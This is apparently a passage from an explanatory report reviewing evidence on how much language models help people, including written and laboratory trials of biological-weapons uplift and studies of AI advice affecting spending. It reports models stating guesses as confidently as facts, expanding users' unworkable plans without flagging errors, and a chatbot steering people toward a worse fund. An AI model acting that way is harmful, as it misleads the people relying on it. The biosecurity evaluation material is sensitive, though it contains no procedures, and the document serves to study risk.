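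Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT. The group that had used it did no better than the other group, so there was no sign that they had learned more. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, and tended to overestimate it. A few hours may be too short to learn much data science by any method. But someone who can do a task only with a model's help may not be able to tell when the help is wrong, and practice with ChatGPT doesn't seem to have made the consultants better at this.

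### What is left to the user

To benefit from advice, a person normally has to describe her situation, choose from the suggestions and carry out her choice. The four studies divided these tasks differently.

| Study | Who described the situation? | Who selected the advice? | Who carried it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues | The business owner | The business owner | The business owner |
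| Bean and colleagues | The participant, from a scenario written by doctors | The participant | Nobody |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | Members of the public, with figures adjusted by the researchers | A second model, using fixed rules | A simulated person who always obeyed |
| Wiles and colleagues | The researchers, who set the task | The consultant | The consultant, with ChatGPT's help |

The results look best where the researchers did part of the work. The consultants received a clearly defined problem, and the simulated savers never hesitated or picked the wrong suggestion. The Kenyan owners had to do everything themselves, and the weaker ones changed what they did because of the advice and ended up worse off. The four studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this is the reason, but the Oxford conversations show directly that people can lose a correct answer before they try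 to use it.

The type of task matters too. A consultant can copy code from ChatGPT and run it, and an error message often shows at once that something is wrong. Otis and colleagues point out that business advice can't be copied and pasted like this. An owner who lowers her prices may wait weeks to learn whether it was a mistake, and even then she can't be sure the price change caused the results she sees.

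A better model could help users describe their situation by asking questions, as a doctor does, and help them choose among its suggestions by explaining what each one depends on. But the questions only help if the user knows the answers or can find them out. The woman in Bassetlaw can't tell a model that the office workers on her street bring lunch from home, because she doesn't know it yet.

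## What have written tests shown about help with dangerous projects?

The Stanford team could pay people to carry out research ideas, but researchers can't do the same with projects that could kill people, so they test only written work. Participants answer questions or write plans, some with a model and some without, and experts grade the results. These tests can measure uplift only in what people write. Most of the published ones concern biological weapons.

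### Attack plans on a nine-point scale

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early RAND exercise that used models from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours per person.

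Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan received one score for its biology and another for its operations, and the researchers combined them by multiplying the two and taking the square root. This penalises a plan that is strong in one half and weak in the other. For example, one plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations:

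viability = √(1.25 × 4.50) ≈ 2.37

An ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

The exercise had only twelve teams, so it is weak evidence that the models were no help. The 95% interval implied by the published figures runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, so the exercise partly tested that model's safeguards rather than its knowledge.

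The scores depended more on who was in the team than on whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with unusual backgrounds. Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all fifteen, although both had a model. The third was very experienced with language models and scored highest, but the researchers attributed its biology score mainly to careful reading of published research. The graders also didn't discuss its plan when they met to discuss the others. Those discussions lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, which suggests that experts miss faults when they read a plan alone.

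The teams' own impressions did not reliably predict their scores. One team said its model had given it the information it needed, but then received the lowest score of the original twelve teams.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Each person had up to five hours for five research tasks, and the graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

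With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant, and with 100 people the study could detect only very large effects. The experts also used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may have come from that version rather than from their expertise.

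Answers written with GPT-4 also scored slightly higher for completeness, but OpenAI was unsure what this meant. Language models tend to write long answers, while people who search the web often don't write down every useful detail they find. The higher score might therefore reflect more thorough note-taking.

Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned policymakers not to treat either study as conclusive.

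### Novices who outscored experts

The results looked very different two years later. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some participants could use several models from the first half of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. Those without models had to turn off the AI summaries in their search engine.

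Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. Over two months they answered questions from several tests, alternating between working with models and working without them. Another 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. They were each assigned to work either with models or without them, and typically did one longer task. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

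Overall, using the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The gain is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The scores are low partly because several of the tests ask people to pick every correct statement from a list, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

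| Test | Novices with models | Other scores on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices with the internet 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices with the internet 10.4%, experts 31.0%, models alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, models alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Models alone 60.5% |
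| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Models alone 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

Novices using language models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have scored higher with more time.

Models made no detectable difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology exercise. Participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone had received the key research paper, so nobody needed help finding it. If so, much of the benefit on the other tasks may have come from help with finding information rather than understanding it. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

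### Why the model did better without its user

On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who could consult it. This comparison is a little unfair to the novices, who had several models and couldn't know in advance which would do best. But the gap suggests that many of them received a right answer and didn't use it, as happened in the medical trial.

An invented example shows how easily this happens. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and a novice alone answers 10%. She can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong, but she doesn't want to trust it blindly, so she replaces 30% of them, chosen more or less at random, with her own:

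0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

The novice's caution lowers her score by 15 percentage points. She would gain from overruling the model only if she could recognise its mistakes, which requires some of the knowledge she lacks. In the study, 83% of participants with models tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher.

Users could close most of this gap without any improvement in the models, because copying an answer takes no skill, so it would be a mistake to treat the gap as a safety margin. Complete deference is less attractive outside a test, though, because one wrong step accepted on trust can ruin a whole project instead of losing a single mark.

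The participants were also far too confident in their answers. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Those without models were right about 35% of the time at the same level of confidence, so the models made people better at judging their answers.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, people using models did better than any model alone. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that working together helps on more open questions. But the scores may have been inflated, because a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped using the exam early for that reason.

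Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly slowed people down, but not mentioning a problem is weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

### One fatal error is enough

A person can score well on separate questions and still be unable to write a procedure whose parts must all be right. Anthropic has tested people on writing longer documents of this kind. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it reviewed.

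As Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 explains, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to require stricter protections, and it released the model with those protections in place. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks.)

In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of two more trials in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical checks, and failing any one of these would guarantee that the whole procedure failed.

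| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six who had only the internet, but none of the protocols was complete. The Mythos Preview group's average protocol passed about three quarters of the critical checks and, by the rubric's definition, still would not have worked. Its best protocol had two critical failures, as did the Opus 4.6 group's best. The newer model improved the average result but not the best one, which may matter more when a single success would be a disaster.

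These groups are small, and the trials were not identical. For example, the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the others had three days, which may help explain why Opus 4.6 appears worse than Opus 4.5. The agent did about as well as the biologists who used the same model, so the biologists' training seems to have added little to the score.

In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write detailed plans for a catastrophic biological agent. The graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. They found technical gaps in even the best plans and thought the results were similar to those with earlier models. Because all ten participants had the model, "uplift" here means only the graders' opinion of how much it contributed.

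Anthropic also measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, and not against today's search engines and free models.

### Who notices the mistakes

The graders of those ten plans noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes expanded on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. Experts who tested the model separately saw the same problem, and added that the model stated guesses as confidently as established facts. Several of them thought it helped most where the user knew least. One pointed out that this impression might be partly an illusion, because people find it hard to spot errors outside their own field.

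Anthropic also found that users of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, were more likely to catch the model's errors if they knew how to challenge its recommendations. Other users carried the errors into their plans. These errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model readily revised its plans when users objected, but it did not usually raise the problem itself.

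However, the same system card describes an exercise in which expertise mattered less. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from an invented disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and one of the other teams beat a specialist's team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

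The specialists noticed that parts of a plan conflicted, which the model had not flagged. If the graders could not reliably see the effect of the specialists' knowledge in the finished documents, the plans may have been equally good, or the grading may have missed differences that would matter in a field. Five teams, all with access to the model, are too few to tell which.

These judgements influence what companies release and to whom. Anthropic decided in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 could not help enough with new kinds of weapon to cross its higher risk threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved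 an expert meaningful time. In chemistry, two experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, agrees that the model is probably below the threshold. It criticises the decision for relying heavily on the opinions of a few people, perhaps fewer than ten, without an independent check. With three chemistry experts, replacing one could completely change the findings.

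### What a good grade is worth

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that current assessments create a false sense of security and that developers rely too heavily on the idea that dangerous projects need tacit knowledge. They use case studies, including one of a terrorist who successfully carried out complex chemical work, to identify what makes technical projects succeed and how much of it a model can put into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult laboratory procedure and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

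The terrorist's case shows that an outsider can do more than many people expect, but we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed. He also succeeded without a chatbot, so his case is not evidence that chatbots help. The conversations with the models are limited as evidence because nobody followed the instructions. Brent is also a molecular biologist, and a novice might not have got equally good guidance.

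Still, Brent and McKelvey are right to focus on motivated people, and a low grade can understate the danger. The biologists in Anthropic's protocol trial had 16 hours, while someone determined to cause harm could spend years. That person could also notice mistakes and try again, so an error that a rubric counts as fatal might only delay them. Graders may even mark down a plan for omitting a step that any trained person would take without being told.

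The opposing argument is that grades overstate how much models help, because graders see only the written answer. Models are good at producing a lot of text, which was OpenAI's worry about its completeness scores. Zhang and colleagues also found that answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear. Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning, and Anthropic stresses that even experts would find it difficult to carry out a protocol with a perfect score.

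Both sides have a point, because a grader can fail a plan that would have worked after a few repairs and pass one that would not work at all. How much to trust a grade depends on what is known about where such plans fail. For a published procedure, other scientists have already found where attempts go wrong, and a rubric can list those points. Nobody has that record for a new kind of attack, so graders have to predict what would happen. Experts in the Stanford study also had to predict how new research ideas would turn out, and their ratings were a poor guide to the results.

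Comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the grades themselves. If graders give everyone a point too many, the difference between people with and without a model stays the same. But the comparison is biased if graders favor the long, orderly documents that models write. Hiding who used a model doesn't fix this, because graders still see the style. Scoring against a list of critical errors should be less prone to this bias than scoring on overall impression.

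Software can grade far more documents than a few experts can, but has the same difficulty. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a language model write instructions for common laboratory procedures and graded them automatically. The instructions were relevant, but the researchers say the grader's accuracy needs more rigorous study. They also list the order of steps as one of the things that are hard to capture in a rubric.

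To learn how many well-rated procedures would work, someone has to try them rather than grade more of them. Researchers can do this safely only by substituting harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills.

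## What happened when novices had to do the laboratory work?

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves molecular biology. The non-profit Active Site ran the experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices with complex laboratory work. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

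### Eight weeks without a teacher

About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site paid them by the hour and gave everyone a four-hour lesson in using language models. It then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous conversations, were off.

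The internet group could search the web, watch YouTube and read forums, but Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Nobody in either group could email an expert or post a question online, and nobody was supposed to study the tasks at home.

The study had 39 four-hour sessions and five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid with a pipette, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Participants were told the goal of each task but not how to reach it. They had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment, and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

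The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. Before the trial began, the researchers had chosen their main measure, the share of people who succeeded at the "core sequence" of cell culture, cloning and virus production.

### Nine people finished

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The table gives the results for each task. The success rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the risk ratios (the rate with models divided by the rate without them) come from the paper.

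| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Core sequence (three middle tasks) | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

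None of these differences is statistically significant. The result for the core sequence depends on so few people that one more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal, and three more would have given a risk ratio of about 1.4.

Active Site explains the low completion rate by saying that the chance of finishing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each one. Multiplying the rates in the table gives about 2% with models and 1% without, but the actual rates were much higher because successes at different tasks, like errors in a long plan, are not independent. Nobody could start virus production before succeeding at cell culture, and the same able or persistent people probably succeeded at several tasks.

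The strongest evidence that the models helped comes from cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The second result is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also tested only for improvement, and testing for harm as well would roughly double the p-values.

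People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and usually in fewer attempts. The average counts anyone who finished the study without succeeding as having taken its full length, so part of the six-day difference comes from the higher success rate rather than from faster work.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into smaller steps, such as requesting the correct materials. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so a group that starts more often will tend to lead at every step. In a statistical analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

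### What a range from 0.74 to 2.62 means

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model that also accounted for differences in participants' skill. They had not planned this analysis in advance. They estimated that language models would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate was higher because the analysis also used results from tasks such as cell culture, where many more people succeeded and the group with language models did better.

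The interval includes 1, so we can't conclude that the models helped, although the same analysis gives an 85.5% probability that they helped at least slightly on a typical task. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is only a 2.5% chance that the true factor is above 2.62, so these models are unlikely to have made novices like these several times as successful.

A result of "no significant difference" does not show that a model is safe, because even a factor inside the interval could matter, depending on the project. If 6.6% of novices complete the core sequence with the internet alone, then at the upper end of the interval, 2.35, about 15.5% would complete it with a model, or nine more people in every hundred. Few people would worry about that increase if the project were running a food stall, but it would be serious if the project were making a dangerous virus.

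Even so, novices' odds of a correct answer on written tests were about four times as high when they used models from the same period. If that benefit had carried over fully to laboratory work, the results there should have differed far more between novices with and without a model.

### Where the help ran out

The participants' conversations with the models suggest that how much the models helped depended on the task. People had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for cell culture, a routine procedure in which many small details can vary without ruining the result. Cloning required a specific design, so the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular fragments and materials, and they often got these wrong. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

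The results for cloning show a similar pattern. Hong and colleagues set an intermediate milestone of getting at least one of two DNA constructs nearly right, which 22 people in the model group reached, compared with 18 in the internet group. But only 12 in the model group went on to get both constructs exactly right, against 14 in the internet group. The numbers are small enough that this could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if models are good at getting people close to a solution and less good at getting every detail right.

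Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio later analysed the transcripts. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

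In the Active Site trial, about four in five novices passed a demanding pipetting test without a teacher. Those who passed typically needed five attempts with models and eight without. This complicates the usual explanation for why chatbots are of limited help with laboratory work. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists, like plumbers and surgeons, learn by watching a more experienced person and failing repeatedly, and she says that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts at pipetting before it works. The trial doesn't refute her, because some materials are harder to pipette than the dye in this test, but it does show that beginners can learn the basic skill alone.

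Cell culture is an even better example. The researchers expected it to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people normally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group still succeeded. Much of this knowledge is what Collins calls somatic, but people seem to have needed time, equipment and something to imitate more than an in-person mentor.

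Many novices copied techniques from YouTube videos. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show how to angle a tube and how quickly to move, details that are hard to follow in writing even when the writer knows them. The group with language models searched the internet less than the other group but kept watching videos.

Cloning fits the tacit-knowledge explanation less well, because choosing DNA fragments involves applying rules to symbols, which a person could do entirely on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes the same weakness in models when no lab work was involved. Models had become good at finding DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to design a complete plasmid (a ring of DNA) and sometimes joined the pieces in the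 wrong order.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, concludes that the mental barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The gap between the written tests and the laboratory results fits that conclusion, but other findings from the trial fit it less well. The models seem to have helped most with cell culture, which is a physical skill, and their clearest mistakes were in design.

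### Questions that nobody asked

In the model group, 40% of people apparently never uploaded an image, though the true figure may be lower because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. These people left a possible source of help unused, since a photograph of a cell culture or an unfamiliar machine might have conveyed more than a paragraph of description. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in mid-2025 models began to outperform experts on questions that combined laboratory images with a novice's request for help.

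Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use of the models nor more uploaded images predicted success at cell culture. For heavier use, the 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.71 to 2.73, which is consistent with a considerable benefit or a modest harm. Participants also chose how much to use the models. Those whose cells kept dying may have asked for more help than those whose cells were thriving, so heavy use could look useless even if it helped.

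Participants with access to the models sent them an average of 23 messages a day, but their confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks. People in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the loss of confidence probably reflects experience with the models and not just eight weeks of difficult work. People who have only imagined using a tool may therefore misjudge how useful it is.

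### Evidence from two other laboratories

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had run a much smaller pilot. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to complete a common three-day procedure in which bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT running on o1, with a research mode that searches the web at length.

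On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, the ChatGPT group would lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. An expert also offered help to anyone who was stuck, sometimes with how to phrase a question to the model. This makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers call the results consistent with uplift but too limited to measure it.

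In the pilot, the researchers let volunteers talk to a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear, expecting this to suit beginners better than text. Most found it distracting and went back to reading. This version also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, although some people then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

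*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), another commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that in the laboratory such an error can waste hours or lead a frustrated beginner to improvise unsafely. The missing button was easy to notice, but a wrong DNA fragment looks like any other item on an order list, and the mistake may only show up days later.

The UK AI Security Institute sounds more optimistic. It reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. But its public account gives no success rates and mentions no comparison group. Most novices with only the internet succeeded at cell culture in the Active Site trial, so success with a model is not by itself evidence of uplift. As before, the link with heavier use may arise because more determined people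 both ask more questions and work harder. The Institute's findings don't contradict Hong and colleagues' result, because their interval is wide enough to include a real benefit.

The institute found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. Staff had also tested selected model-written protocols in a real laboratory to check that the scoring made sense. This is stronger evidence than grading on paper alone, but it doesn't show how often the novices could have carried out what they wrote.

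### The models are already old

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. A search in early October 2026 found no laboratory trial with 2026 models. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relies on the Active Site trial to describe what novices can do in the laboratory, and calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed.

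Models would probably help novices more in a new trial. Many of the models' mistakes were in sequence design, where software can check much of an answer, and models have improved quickly on tasks with checkable answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments. A model that designed the DNA correctly would remove one of the main obstacles the novices faced in 2025.

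It is much harder to predict how much this would raise the share of participants who finish. They would still have to do the work by hand, and users in the medical trial often failed to use correct answers a model had given them. Better models could therefore raise success at cloning considerably while barely changing success at other tasks. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* has £100 million in government funding and may be able to support such work.

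### The participants were not determined attackers

The novices had only four hours of training, and people who use models every day in 2026 may get far more from them. A determined attacker would also have more time, as with the written plans, and could pay for help. Hong and colleagues accept that more skilled users might have achieved more, and warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

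But other features of the trial made the work easier than a real project. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, so participants didn't have to obtain anything or avoid attention. It also simplified some tasks, especially cloning, and provided ready-made materials for virus production, so people who had failed at cloning could still attempt virus production. Even the people who succeeded at all three core tasks had not shown that they could complete a whole project.

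These features affect the success rates in both groups, but their effect on the difference between the groups isn't obvious. If a model is especially useful for finding suppliers and planning purchases, the trial might have missed some of the uplift. The uplift might also have been smaller if the internet group could have asked questions on a forum, as people outside the trial can. The result is therefore best read as an estimate for ordinary beginners in a good laboratory, and we should be careful about adjusting it up or down for anyone else.

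### Should the trial have studied experts?

Some people who worry about biological weapons think that novices are the wrong group to test. They argue that a trained biologist knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and already has the manual skills, so she may benefit from a better model long before a beginner does. If governments wait until novices succeed in trials, they may be warned too late. Two past cases give this view some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had people with scientific degrees in its biological programme, and the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

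One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a thousand has the relevant training, helping everyone else slightly could add more danger than helping the trained few a great deal. The danger added by each group depends on how many people would try, multiplied by how much the model raises their chance of success. Nobody currently knows these numbers. About 6% of novices completed a simplified sequence in a well-stocked laboratory, so their chance of completing a real project may be so small that even doubling it would add little danger.

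Another reply is that experts have less to learn. A virologist doesn't need a chatbot to explain cell culture, so she could gain almost nothing from one on the tasks where novices gain most. People in between, such as a chemist who wants to work with living cells, may gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that models may help such people move into a neighbouring field. They would know enough laboratory practice to use good advice.

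Hong and colleagues found no sign that biology experience changed how much people gained from the models. But they had admitted only beginners, so they couldn't measure the effect on trained biologists. Nobody had found a controlled laboratory trial with experts by May 2026, so the claims that experts gain more and that they have little left to gain are both plausible but untested.

*From Protocol to Pipette* raises a further case, in which a novice designs an experiment with a model's help and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would no longer matter, but mistakes in the design still would unless the staff noticed and corrected them. Staff who understood the design well enough to do that might also recognize its purpose, whereas an automated laboratory might detect neither the mistakes nor the purpose.

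## How does giving a good plan differ from influencing the world?

*Influence* is a change in what people do, or in the state of the world, caused by an action, message or system. The novices in the Active Site trial had a laboratory, materials and eight weeks of paid time. Someone who gets a plan from a chatbot usually has to find such things herself, and the plan changes nothing until she does. Bad advice that people follow can have more influence than a good plan that no one carries out.

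### What a plan needs besides being right

NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes how Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, gave Meta's new agent Muse access to his email. Muse found that he had paid about $70 for a pair of dress shirts that the same store was now selling for less, and suggested that he ask for a price match. The store refused. Muse then suggested how to ask for a one-time exception, Lindsey sent the request, and the store refunded $54.11.

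The idea was simple, but it still depended on several other things. The food stall in Bassetlaw needs the same kinds of things in much larger amounts:

| What the plan needs | Lindsey's refund | The food stall |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants the result | He asks again after a refusal | She keeps going through weeks of poor sales |
| Access | His inbox | A street where the council allows trading |
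| Money | None | A trailer, insurance and ingredients |
| Skill | Sending a message | Making good flatbreads quickly |
| Other people's cooperation | The store agrees | The council, suppliers and customers all agree |
| Time to notice and correct mistakes | A refusal costs him nothing | She has three months, and can't easily return the trailer |

A rough calculation shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a project succeeds only if the plan is sound and everything else falls into place, and that the two are independent:

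chance of success = chance that the plan is sound × chance that everything else works

A better adviser raises the chance of having a good plan from 40% to 80%. For someone with a 5% chance of getting everything else right, the chance of success rises from 2% to 4%. For someone with a 90% chance, it rises from 36% to 72%. Both people's chances double, but the first gains 2 percentage points and the second gains 36. This could be one reason why only the stronger businesses in the Kenyan trial may have gained from their assistant.

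### Five minutes about inflation

The most familiar way for a model's output to have an effect is for a person to take its advice. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) tested this in *What Would Jeeves Do?* with about 4,000 Americans, recruited online in July 2026 and randomly divided into four groups. One group learned the recent inflation rate, and another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither.

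The researchers wanted to explain why people who expect higher inflation often do so little about it. They suspected that many people don't know what to do. Someone who expects prices to rise could buy a car now, pay off a loan or move her savings, but may do none of these.

Economists use the term *pass-through* for how strongly a change in beliefs changes behaviour. In an invented example, people who learn that inflation is one percentage point higher than they thought spend $10 more a month if they get no advice, and $5 less if they talk to an AI. The advice changes how people act on the same change in beliefs. The experiment needed four groups to detect this because researchers have to vary beliefs and advice separately.

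Respondents mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that this advice changed how much respondents' expectations affected their planned and actual spending. The conversation hardly changed how uncertain people were about inflation, how they explained it, or how well they understood economic concepts.

People can act on advice without learning enough to judge it. An assistant's advice to spend less is sensible for a family whose wages have fallen behind prices, but it may be a mistake for someone who needs a new boiler anyway and keeps the money in an account that pays less than inflation. If both follow the advice, the drop in their spending shows that the assistant influenced them, but it doesn't show who was better off.

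### Bad advice works too

An experiment with a known right answer makes the difference clearer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. The share who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as influential when participants were told that a bank had provided it and had an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

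Zac and Gal found a more ordinary kind of influence in a laboratory experiment with real purchases. They randomly assigned shoppers to traditional search, GPT, Gemini or a customised AI system. They report in ProMarket that people who used conversational AI spent more. With the customised system, the average increase was over one euro, which was a lot given the shoppers' small budgets. Judging by Amazon ratings, they didn't get better products for the extra money.

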